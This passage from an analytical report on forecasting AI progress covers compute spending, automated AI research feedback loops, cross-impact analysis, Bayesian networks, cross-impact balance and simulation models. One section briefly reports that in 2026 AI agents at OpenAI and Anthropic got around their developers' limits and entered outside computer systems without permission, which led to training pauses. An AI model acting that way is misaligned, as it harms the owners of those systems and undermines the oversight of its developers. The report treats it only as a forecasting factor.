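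Investors were uneasy in November 2026. In a Bank of America survey cited by PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), 52% of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months. The four large cloud companies and Oracle had spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. Only Microsoft generated enough cash to cover its spending, with $18.6 billion left over, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. The other four overspent by about $50 billion. If those four had spent only the cash their operations generated, the five companies' total would have been about 22% lower. Customers seemed more committed than investors. None of the 180 executives at large US companies whom PYMNTS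 surveyed between May and July planned to cut their AI budget.

Long-term contracts can delay the effect of revenue on compute. Anthropic's filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, of which $451.6 billion falls due by the end of 2030, or about $108 billion a year. In the third quarter Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on compute. At that ratio, $108 billion of compute would need about $184 billion of revenue. The company's target for 2028 is $190–200 billion, so it has contracted for roughly the compute it could afford if its plans work out. According to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026), the company also warns in the filing that growth may slow sharply. If it does, the contracts would probably keep compute growing for some time after revenue had stalled. An analyst who asks a panel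 how revenue affects compute should therefore specify a forecast date, since revenue may hardly affect compute in 2027 but affect it a great deal in 2030.

### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems can also speed up their own development without help from customers. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Also in September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Both companies assessed themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

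A share of the work also isn't a gain in speed. If AI does a quarter of the tasks almost instantly, researchers still have to do the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the limit this sets. Suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the others. Even with unlimited compute, research capacity can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)),

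where L is the capacity of the human researchers alone. The number σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and the formula applies when it lies between 0 and 1.

With σ at 0.5, AI that can do 26% of the tasks multiplies capacity by at most 1.8. The limit is 4 at 50% of the tasks and 100 at 90%, so automating the last few tasks raises it far more than automating the first few. The limit is also very sensitive to σ, which nobody has measured well. At 26% of the tasks, the limit is 1.5 if σ is 0.2 and 4.5 if σ is 0.8.

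Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. That would fit a limit of about 1.8, although "leading" a piece of work is different from being able to do it alone. It doesn't contradict METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, because METR didn't measure the cause, and more compute or staff could explain part of the acceleration.

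Cunningham and colleagues ask a more demanding question. Would progress in AI keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing? They call this self-sustaining acceleration and show that it requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

1. The return to research, which is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. (Algorithmic efficiency is high when a model needs little compute to reach a given level.) They assume that both triple every year, so this number is 1.
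2. The proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They have almost no direct evidence for this.
3. The number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. They estimate this at 6.5.

The second number must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

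To see how close AI companies are to a 15% productivity gain per point, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that AI hardly helped engineers at the start. More recently, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and reaching 15% would have taken more than a ninefold gain. The paper considers even the fourfold figure an overestimate, and concludes that the feedback is "not currently strong enough".

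This conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If we use that estimate in the formula and change nothing else, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% gain. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and effort may well be growing faster than the paper assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The conclusion depends just as much on the productivity figure. If engineers were only twice as productive, the gain would be 4.4% per point, and the feedback would fall short on either estimate of algorithmic progress.

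Even a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself makes the drivers depend on one another. On the paper's figures, if a laboratory increased its research effort by 1%, its algorithms would eventually improve by 1%. Better algorithms would make AI researchers more capable, raising research effort by a further 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on. The total improvement in algorithms would be about 2.3%, more than twice what a forecaster who treated research and capability as independent would expect.

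Those later rounds take time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a delay before a better AI system makes research more productive, and allows for some of the benefit to be lost. If the delay were six months, a study forecasting one year ahead would capture at most the first three rounds, or 1.9% out of the 2.3%.

The loop also seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models in 2025. A panel's 2025 estimate of this link would probably be too low now.

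### Algorithms that need compute

Many forecasts treat compute and algorithms as separate trends and multiply them. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, the model is assumed to improve as though it had nine times the compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. To explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, they took a small modern language model, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to perform as well as before.

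The improvements were not independent. If they had been, multiplying their separate gains would have made a modern model 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that language models used before about 2017. The measured gain was 7.9 times.

The gain also depended on scale. At a higher level of performance, which takes more compute to reach, the modern model was 29 times as efficient. Extrapolating to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023, the paper estimates that switching from LSTMs to transformers, the design behind today's language models, made training 352 times as efficient. A better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data contributed a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the progress the paper could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. For someone training very small models throughout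 the period, all the progress in algorithms may have improved efficiency by a factor of only about 20.

If this is right, a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress as well, because the best ideas give their full benefit only in larger training runs. The shortage would also make these ideas harder to recognise, since they can look unimpressive in small tests.

The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, however. The models tested had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), while commercial models have many billions. The study also stops at 2023, before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reading of the findings, in which researchers found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing.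 If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of a fixed amount.

The Epoch index doesn't settle whether the benefit of a better algorithm depends on compute, because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. The paper explains that its estimate of algorithmic progress would vary with compute if this assumption were false.

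A related question is whether a laboratory with plenty of researchers, human or artificial, can manage with little compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded when compute became cheaper relative to wages. If companies buy much more compute per employee when its relative price falls, the two are substitutes, and σ, now measured for compute and labour, is above 1. If they keep the ratio about the same, σ is close to 0, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

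Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ depends on how they count compute. It is 2.58 when they count the raw amount and −0.10 when they count how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest model. Their theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. The second way of counting seems closer to how laboratories work if Gundlach and colleagues are right that small experiments can miss the best ideas.

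We can't tell from the data which of the two is right, because there are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and no direct figures for research compute. Whitfill and Wu assume research compute was always a third of training compute. If the true ratio was different but constant, this would do little harm, but if it changed over time, their second estimate could be badly off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs in 2024, so the ratio is poorly known even for one company in one year.

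A cross-impact study can't reduce this uncertainty to a pair of events. Suppose a panel estimates how automated research would affect capability. If σ is near 2.58, the effect could be large regardless of chip supply. If σ is near 0, automated research would help a great deal when chips are plentiful and hardly at all when they are scarce. The panel would have to give separate estimates for plentiful and scarce chips, but a standard matrix allows only one.

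In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) base their forecast on the assumption that compute is the bottleneck. In their model, growth in METR's time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, so if compute grows half as fast, time horizons do too. They tested one part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share algorithms but differ in compute. A single relationship between compute and time horizon explained 91% of the variation. Using OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, they forecast that the slowdown would delay a 50% time horizon of one month from 2029 to 2033.

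Both dates now look too late. They are based on time horizons doubling every seven months, but at the pace reported in November 2026, models would reach one working month in 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The faster pace is also hard to reconcile with the model's assumption that time horizons grow in proportion to compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. If time horizons now double about every four months, they are growing faster than compute. World capacity is only a rough guide to how much compute one laboratory uses for research, but the difference suggests that something besides compute, perhaps AI's own contribution to research, has started to matter more.

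### Shortages that affect several drivers

A data centre needs chips, memory and electricity, and a shortage of any one leaves the others idle. AI companies use the same data centres to train models, run experiments and serve customers. A shortage therefore slows training and experiments, and also limits the revenue that would pay for the next data centre.

The reported effects of late suppliers and local opposition are still small. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, according to Fitzgerald. The cut was about 3% of the plan. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. The four largest spenders plan to invest more than eight times that amount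 in 2026 alone.

Spending figures can hide a shortage, though. When chips or memory are scarce, their prices rise, and a company that pays 20% more for the same equipment reports higher spending without getting any more compute. None of these figures shows which component is holding construction back, which a government would need to know to relieve the shortage.

Scarcity also makes laboratories' access to chips negatively correlated, because if total supply is fixed, more chips for one laboratory mean fewer for the rest. Their combined compute is then easier to predict than any single laboratory's share. The shares still matter when forecasting whether any laboratory will reach a certain capability, because one laboratory with most of the chips may reach it sooner than five with equal amounts.

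### Capability that slows its own growth

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had entered outside computer systems without permission. The agents were capable enough to get around the limits their developers had set. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After a further incident in September, OpenAI said it would stop other training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

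Development evidently continued afterwards. OpenAI's median researcher used more AI agents in October than in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra existed by the time Hong compared models on Epoch's real-world tasks. Neither fact shows when full training resumed.

The direction of this link is clear, but its size is guesswork. If time horizons double every four months, a complete two-week halt would leave them about 8% shorter than they would otherwise have been. The pauses covered only part of the companies' work, so their direct effect was probably smaller. A six-month halt would leave time horizons at about a third of the level they would otherwise have reached.

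Incidents can also slow progress through politics. Cunningham and colleagues say political barriers should be taken more seriously because the Trump administration's reaction to Claude Mythos departed from its earlier hands-off approach. They add that even minor obstacles to releasing models would slow revenue and therefore spending on compute. A panel that scores only the length of a training pause would miss this effect.

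### Judgements that expire

Foresight studies take months, and AI may change too much in that time for the early answers to remain useful. Over an eight-month study, time horizons would quadruple if they doubled every four months, grow by a factor of 4.7 if they doubled every 3.6 months, and more than double even at the old rate of every seven months.

The UK's Government Office for Science developed its first AI scenarios for 2030 in 2023 and published them at least 15 months later, in April 2025. At the old rate, time horizons would have grown more than fourfold in that time. Its updated set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, appeared in June 2026 and cites a time horizon of 12 hours as of February. By November, the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week, more than three times as long.

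Financial forecasts can become outdated even faster. In October, investors cut their year-end forecasts for Anthropic to about $74 billion (apparently its run rate), and the company passed that figure before the month ended.

Delay can also make a panel's answers incoherent. Suppose the experts give automated research an initial probability of 0.3 in January, and a record training run 0.5. In May the analyst asks how likely automated research would be if the training run happened, and they say 0.8. With these initial probabilities, the range check allows at most 0.6. But the experts may not have made a mistake. If the news since January has raised their initial probability for automated research to 0.5, an answer of 0.8 is coherent. The analyst should therefore collect the initial and conditional estimates in the same session.

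Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. They recommend agreeing in advance on events that would trigger a reassessment, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. That may happen soon. Anthropic's index rose by about 25 percentage points between February and August 2026, and another rise of the same size would take it past 50% in February 2027. "Leading" research is not the same as automating it, but researchers who began a study in late 2026 might well have to revise their assumptions before finishing it.

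A panel can save time by updating some answers more often than others. With six events, it could revise the six initial probabilities every month and the 30 conditional ones only when a trigger occurs. The analyst would have to repeat the coherence checks after each revision, since the old conditional probabilities may be inconsistent with the new initial ones. The conditional probabilities will also become outdated where the link between events is changing, as AI's contribution to research seems to be.

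### Is the total easier to forecast than its parts?

Despite these links, Epoch's index has risen at a nearly constant rate of about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a forecaster could extend that trend and ignore the drivers.

There is a good statistical case for forecasting an index of AI capability by extending its past trend instead of adding up separate forecasts for each driver. Suppose compute and algorithms each add seven points a year to the index, and the forecast for each has a standard deviation of three points. If the two are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 4.2 points. With a correlation of 0.8, it rises to 5.7 because the two forecasts tend to miss in the same direction. With a correlation of −0.8, as when researchers respond to a shortage of compute by finding better algorithms, it falls to 1.9. A forecaster who adds up the drivers has to know the correlation,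 while one who extends the index doesn't, because its past movements already reflect whatever the correlation has been.

However, a steady index doesn't show that the links are weak. Spending, staff and compute have all grown extremely fast, and the index might have slowed without that growth. AI's help with research may also have been offset by research getting harder, which *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* calls "frontier hardening". Strong feedback with rising difficulty could produce the same straight line as weak feedback with constant difficulty. These two cases would look different only if something changed, for example if compute stopped growing.

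Forecasts also depend on which index is extrapolated. Over roughly the period in which Epoch's index rose steadily, the doubling time of METR's time horizon fell from seven months to about four, and the growth rate of Anthropic's own index nearly doubled. Forecasters have to choose a measure before they know which one will stay on its trend.

The Government Office for Science has moved some way towards forecasting overall capability. For its 2026 scenarios, it moved constraints such as compute and data from a critical uncertainty about ownership and access to "Capability", because they have "a more direct correlation" with it. This avoids treating closely linked factors as independent, but readers who see that capability growth has slowed or taken off in a scenario have to look further to find out which input was responsible.

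For a forecast of a year or less, extending the index is probably the better choice. Contracts already fix much of the compute, and forecasting each driver separately would add more error than insight. Extending the index is riskier over longer periods. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow 64-fold in two years. If compute growth halves and Whitfill and colleagues are right that time horizons follow it, they will grow only eightfold.

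A forecaster can combine the two approaches by starting from the trend and asking a panel only about events that would change it, such as a collapse in investor confidence or a long halt to training. The panel then has far fewer judgements to make, but it has to consider the drivers together, because a loss of confidence would cut spending, leave less compute for experiments and, if Gundlach and colleagues are right, reduce the benefit of better algorithms.

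## Methods that represent dependence directly

A panel can't keep all the links between drivers in mind, because even six events form 15 pairs. It needs a way to write the links down and work out what they imply. Probabilistic cross-impact analysis and cross-impact balance both do this with modified versions of the matrix. Forecasters can use conditional questions to study a few links closely, or build simulation models that express the links as equations and calculate how the drivers change over time.

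### One number for each pair

Gordon's matrix asks for two conditional probabilities per pair, and the two often contradict each other under Bayes' rule. Roponen and Salo ask for one number instead, the cross-impact multiplier, which they take from the 2021 paper by Salo and colleagues:

C = P(A|B) / P(A).

The multiplier is the same in both directions, because P(A|B)/P(A) and P(B|A)/P(B) both equal the joint probability divided by P(A) × P(B). In the earlier example, a record training run has a probability of 0.5 and automated research 0.3. Learning that the run has happened raises the probability of automated research to 0.5, and learning that research has been automated raises the probability of the run to 0.83. The multiplier is 1.67 in both cases. The panel gives only one answer for this pair, so it can't give two inconsistent ones.

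But a multiplier of 1.67 doesn't show whether either event helps cause the other, or which one does, so a government considering funding or blocking the training run still has to study the causes separately.

Contradictions can also arise between pairs, or between the possible outcomes of a single pair. Roponen and Salo use the example of an imaginary island planning its electricity supply, with three possible levels of nuclear power and four of renewables. The multipliers look reasonable, but the twelve joint probabilities they imply add up to 1.014 instead of 1. The 2021 method required experts to keep their statements consistent as they went along, whereas Roponen and Salo accept the contradictions and look for the set of coherent probabilities closest to what the experts said.

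Their program first converts each multiplier C into a joint probability, C × P(A) × P(B). It then assigns a probability to every full combination, minimizing the sum of squared differences from these joint probabilities. The assigned probabilities must add up to 1 and match the experts' initial probabilities exactly.

In the earlier example of three laboratories competing for chips, the panel gave every pair a joint probability of 0.1, but all three pairs cannot have that value at once. The closest coherent value is 0.167 for each pair, which means that a success at one laboratory lowers the others' chances from 0.5 to 0.33, rather than to the panel's 0.2. It also means that at least one laboratory is certain to succeed, which nobody on the panel had stated.

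Fitting every combination at once takes too much memory when there are tens of thousands of them, so Roponen and Salo add one factor at a time. The result then depends on the order in which factors are added. If the program starts with laboratories 1 and 2, it can match the panel's 0.1 for that pair exactly, but all the error from the contradiction then goes into laboratory 3's joint probability with each of the others, which becomes 0.2. The order made very little difference in Roponen and Salo's own tests, but they calculated the test multipliers from coherent distributions, so the multipliers didn't contradict each other.

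The program can also list the multipliers that the fit changed most. An analyst would benefit from reviewing that list with the panel before using the results, especially if the fit has produced a certainty that nobody expected.

### Bayesian networks and the Finnish case

Eleven factors with three outcomes each would need 495 multipliers. Experts can skip many of these by stating that knowing one factor wouldn't help them predict another once they know a third. For example, a panel might decide that the supply of electricity affects AI capability only through the amount of computing it allows. The panel could then ignore electricity when estimating capability if it already knows the amount of computing.

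These statements define a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join the factors that depend on each other directly. Each factor has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the factors that point to it. The boom-or-bust example is a small Bayesian network, with arrows from the economy to chip output, funding and data-centre connections. When an analyst fixes the state of one factor, software updates the probabilities of all the others. In a network built from multipliers, an arrow shows only that knowing one factor helps to predict another, so it needn't run from cause to effect.

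Roponen and Salo used the method to study how 3D printing might affect the Finnish Defence Forces by 2035. A panel of military and research experts met by video for four hours and chose eleven factors, including printing costs, regulation, and the importance of printed spare parts in peacetime and in a crisis. They scored the links from −3 to +3, and the analysts converted these scores into multipliers from 1/3 to 3. A laptop calculated probabilities for all 177,147 combinations in 3.9 seconds.

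The calculation gave a 41% probability that printed spare parts would have no major role in either peacetime or a crisis. The probability that they would matter in either was practically zero if the forces used printed objects only as individual items, or had little access to the digital files that printers need. Roponen and Salo therefore advised starting early on a library of files if the forces wanted to print spare parts at all. The advice is sensible, but the multipliers alone don't support it, because they can't show that collecting files would make printing more important. Roponen and Salo also rely on the fact that building such a library takes time.

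The network was more useful for showing which developments to watch. Printed parts were very likely to matter in a crisis under the most probable combination of the seven factors outside the military, but unlikely to matter at all under a pessimistic combination in which the whole industry slowed down. The state of the industry was therefore a critical uncertainty for the Finnish forces, although they had little control over it.

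The scoring scale could be a problem for AI. With a maximum multiplier of 3, an event with an initial probability of 0.05 can't rise above 0.15 when any one other event occurs, even if an expert thinks automated research would make it nearly certain. In such cases, the panel could state the multiplier directly instead.

A Bayesian network also can't contain a loop, so it can't show greater capability attracting investment that buys compute and raises capability further. An analyst can work around this by including a separate copy of each factor for each year, so that capability in 2027 affects spending in 2028, which affects capability in 2029. This triples the number of factors in a three-year study.

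### Cross-impact balance

Cross-impact balance (CIB) can handle loops, but only without using probabilities. In the method, as described in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009), experts score how strongly each state of one driver promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. A scenario consists of one state for every driver. To test a scenario, the analyst adds up the scores that each possible state of a driver receives from the other drivers' states in that scenario, and repeats this for every driver. The scenario is consistent if every driver is in the state with its highest total, or tied for it.

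Suppose a study has three drivers with two states each: investment rises or falls, compute grows fast or slowly, and training rules are light or strict. The scores below are illustrative. In each column, the opposite state gets the same score with the sign reversed, so a driver should be in the named state when its total is positive.

| If this is the case | Investment rises | Compute grows fast | Rules are light |
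|---|---|---|---|
| Investment rises | – | +3 | 0 |
| Investment falls | – | −3 | 0 |
| Compute grows fast | +2 | – | −2 |
| Compute grows slowly | −2 | – | +1 |
| Rules are light | +1 | +1 | – |
| Rules are strict | −1 | −1 | – |

Fast growth in compute makes strict rules more likely here because more capable systems cause more incidents. There are eight possible scenarios. Four of them combine rising investment with slow compute growth, or falling investment with fast growth, and all four fail because investment has more influence on compute than the rules do. The other four have these totals:

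| Scenario | Investment rises | Compute grows fast | Rules are light | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising, fast, light | +3 | +4 | −2 | No |
| Rising, fast, strict | +1 | +2 | −2 | Yes |
| Falling, slow, light | −1 | −2 | +1 | Yes |
| Falling, slow, strict | −3 | −4 | +1 | No |

A scenario with plenty of money, fast growth and light rules is inconsistent because the growth would bring strict rules. Morphological analysis, an older method, lists every combination of states and removes those judged inconsistent. It might well have kept this scenario, since no two of the states in it are incompatible. CIB weighs how the states influence one another, so it rejects the scenario.

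The result depends on a few scores. If strict rules reduced investment by 3 instead of 1, investment's total in the second scenario would be −1 and the boom would no longer be consistent, leaving only the bust. Adding the scores also assumes that each influence works the same way regardless of the state of the other drivers, so the method can't represent how the benefit of automated research may depend on the supply of chips.

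In larger studies, the test can remove nearly all combinations. Weimer-Jehle's example has five acquaintances who influence one another's opinions, and only 2 of the 243 possible combinations are consistent. Tom and Ray agree with each other in both, although neither directly influences the other. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes an application to global crises with ten drivers, each with three to five states. These produce at least 59,049 combinations, which the standalone program ScenarioWizard tests one by one.

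Analysts can't use CIB to tell whether the boom or the bust is more likely. They can start from every possible scenario, repeatedly move inconsistent drivers to the states that the other drivers most strongly support, and count how many starting points end in each consistent scenario. These counts aren't probabilities, because, as Weimer-Jehle points out, they can change with the rule for updating the drivers.

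The choice of update rule affects the outcome even in the small example. Suppose a panic makes investment fall in the boom scenario. If the analyst always updates the driver that is furthest from its preferred state, compute growth slows, the rules are relaxed, and the world settles in the bust scenario. If the analyst updates all the drivers at once, investment and compute keep switching in opposite directions and the world never settles.

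*From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, extends CIB to such disturbances. Ross's software adds random shocks to the influence scores, makes the shocks stronger in a chosen period, and records how far each simulated path is from a consistent scenario. Other runs use a different matrix throughout, or draw the scores at random to reflect uncertainty about them. This lets an analyst distinguish a path that went wrong because of a single shock from one that depends on how the drivers influence each other.

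Ross tried this on a path to lower carbon emissions, with fifteen drivers and scores from AI-simulated expert panels. In the stress test, which had a stronger shock in 2030, an average of 43% of periods ended in an inconsistent state, partly because the software limited the number of updates per period. When the scores were uncertain, 2.8% of the 500 paths ended in high emissions, an outcome that hardly appeared in the other runs. Ross warns that such shares aren't probabilities of the scenarios, and describes the method as "structured expert judgement stepped through time". A government could use the method to find AI scenarios it had overlooked, but not to decide how much to spend preparing for them.

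### Asking which answers would change the forecast

A forecaster who needs probabilities but can't fill in a whole matrix can take one link at a time and ask how the forecast would change if a given event happened. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) developed a way to choose such questions, and McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Conditional Trees* on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network that leads through a few intermediate events to a final question.

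The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, for about an hour each. They asked each interviewee to name events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change the interviewee's forecast. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and the probability of extinction if it happened. After a first round of quick estimates, they spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question.

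McCaslin and colleagues measured how informative a question was by how much of a forecaster's uncertainty the answer would remove. They used entropy, which for a probability q is

H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

Entropy is greatest at 0.5 and falls to zero when the forecaster is certain. With p, q1 and q0 as defined earlier, the share of uncertainty that an answer would remove is

1 − [p·H(q1) + (1 − p)·H(q0)] / H(q).

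Of the two hypothetical drivers at the start of this report, a more efficient training method accounts for 7.8% of the entropy and chip supply for 5.9%, the same order as the variance formula gave. The two measures differ more when the outcome is unlikely. If an event with a 10% chance would raise the probability of the outcome from 1% to 5%, it accounts for about 2% of the variance but 9% of the entropy.

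The table compares some of the interview questions with popular ones from forecasting websites, using the superforecasters' averages.

| Question | Source | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel or housing | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
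| OpenAI announces that it has solved superintelligence alignment | Website | 0.28% |
| A computer passes a demanding version of the Turing test | Website | 0.27% |
| Governments restrict computing power | Website | 0.13% |

Among questions with a forecast date of 2030 or earlier, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. But even the best question in the table would leave about 94% of the uncertainty, and the averages come from only eight people. McCaslin and colleagues note that the question about people being cut off from money and voting scored high partly because of one strong opinion.

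The choice of questions also depended on who was asked. The experts in the study put the probability of extinction at about 17% on average, and the superforecasters at 0.25%. Both groups ranked that question first among those for 2030. But the experts ranked second a question about AI systems making purchases on their own, which the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of their first ranking. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, an FRI project with some of the same participants, people worried about AI would learn most from questions about alignment, meaning whether AI systems do what their developers intend, while sceptics would learn most from questions about deadly technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. Averaging the two groups would hide this difference. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Conditional forecasting as model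 parameterization*, suggests instead borrowing another forecaster's tree and filling it in with one's own probabilities.

None of these rankings can be used directly in a study of AI capability, because they concern extinction. The Turing test hardly changed the superforecasters' estimate of extinction, but passing it would be stronger evidence of what AI can do. A study of capability would have to replace the final question with one about capability and ask forecasters again.

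Asking questions separately also doesn't show how much their answers overlap. McCaslin and colleagues therefore asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of yes and no answers to four leading questions. The number of combinations doubles with each added question, so ten questions would have 1,024. In August 2024, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) also invited the public to forecast extinction conditional on each of the four. McCaslin and colleagues consider the interviews and question-writing too laborious for most topics, and suggest shorter interviews or help from language models.

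### Simulating the feedback

Conditional questions and Bayesian networks describe what forecasters expect by a given date, whereas a simulation model describes how one year leads to the next, so it can follow a feedback loop over as many years as the analyst chooses. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates such a loop between AI and the world economy. Investment pays for chips and research, which together increase "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do more of the economy's tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

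Each link is an equation. The growth rate of software efficiency S, for example, is

θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ,

where I is research spending and θ sets the overall pace. The exponent φ makes progress harder as software improves, and λ controls how quickly extra spending loses its effect. If φ is 1 and λ is 0.5, doubling software efficiency halves its growth rate, and a company would need to spend four times as much to restore it. A forecaster who thinks research will get harder more slowly can lower φ and run the model again.

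This is a sensitivity analysis, like the tests Gordon ran on his matrix. In *GATE*, the speed of automation depends mainly on the "FLOP gap", the number of tenfold increases in effective compute between the start of further automation and full automation. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, automation would take four years with a gap of 4 and eight years with a gap of 8. Nobody has measured the gap, and Epoch also considers the compute needed for full automation highly uncertain.

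The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has a timelines model that starts instead from METR's time horizon. It extends the horizon to the level at which AI could take over a company's coding, then simulates how that would speed up further research. A much simpler model can show how a sensitivity analysis of such a forecast works. Suppose the 50% time horizon is 40 hours today and doubles every four months. It would reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, in about 23 months. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

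| Input | Values tried | Months until the level is reached |
|---|---|---|
| Level required | One working month; ten working years | 8; 36 |
| Doubling time | 3.6 months; 7 months | 20; 40 |
| Change in doubling time with each doubling | 10% shorter; 10% longer | 18; 28 |
| Time horizon today | 80 hours; 20 hours | 19; 27 |

The required level affects the result most here, and today's time horizon affects it least. This ranking depends on the range the analyst tries for each input and on the values of the other inputs. If the required level is ten working years, making each doubling 10% shorter or longer than the last gives a result of 24 or 54 months, compared with 18 or 28 in the table. Changing one input at a time would miss this, so an analyst should also change the most important inputs together.

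*GATE* is built around feedback, but it treats the amount of hardware and the efficiency of software as independent and multiplies them. Epoch acknowledges this simplification, and experiments by Gundlach and colleagues call it into question. The model also leaves out the supply of data. By default, it assumes that a planner who knows how automation will unfold chooses all investment for society's benefit. It has no natural way to represent a sudden loss of confidence among investors, one of the main risks in late 2026. Epoch offers an optional setting in which the planner is unsure how far automation can go and learns over time, which generally delays investment.

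### Choosing a method

| Method | Suitable number of drivers | Gives probabilities? | Handles feedback? | Demands on experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multipliers and a Bayesian network | About 5 to 12, or more if few are linked | Yes | Only with separate factors for each year | A workshop and up to a few hundred scores |
| Cross-impact balance | About 5 to 15 | No | Yes, but without dates | Often more than a thousand scores |
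| Conditional questions | A handful | Yes | No | Interviews, then about 20 minutes per question |
| Simulation | As many as the modellers can write equations for | Only if the inputs have probabilities | Yes, year by year | Little from a panel, a great deal from modellers |

For the six events from the futures wheels, multipliers seem the best choice. They need 15 answers instead of Gordon's 30, and they produce the probabilities needed to rank critical uncertainties. A government that wants two or three contrasting futures for testing its plans doesn't need to know which is most likely, so it could use CIB. Conditional questions suit an organisation that can follow only a few indicators. A simulation is worth building when the outcome depends on how often a loop repeats, as it does when AI speeds up AI research.

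All four methods largely shift the guesswork from how likely each driver is to multipliers, influence scores or the exponents in an equation, which most people have less experience estimating. But a forecaster who multiplies the initial probabilities is also guessing the multipliers, by assuming that they all equal 1.

A rough estimate of dependence can be better than assuming independence when the links are strong, but worse when they are weak. In the boom-or-bust example, the probability that all three conditions hold was 0.26, against 0.125 under independence. A panel that guessed a probability for each condition of 0.7 in a boom and 0.3 in a bust, instead of the correct 0.8 and 0.2, would get 0.185. One that guessed 0.9 and 0.1 would get 0.365. Both results are far off, but closer than 0.125. With the weak common cause, the correct answer was 0.129. A panel that guessed 0.65 and 0.35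 instead of 0.55 and 0.45 would get 0.159, which is further off than the 0.125 from assuming independence. The links between investment, compute and research appear strong enough to justify an estimate, while a link that the experts can barely detect is often best left out.

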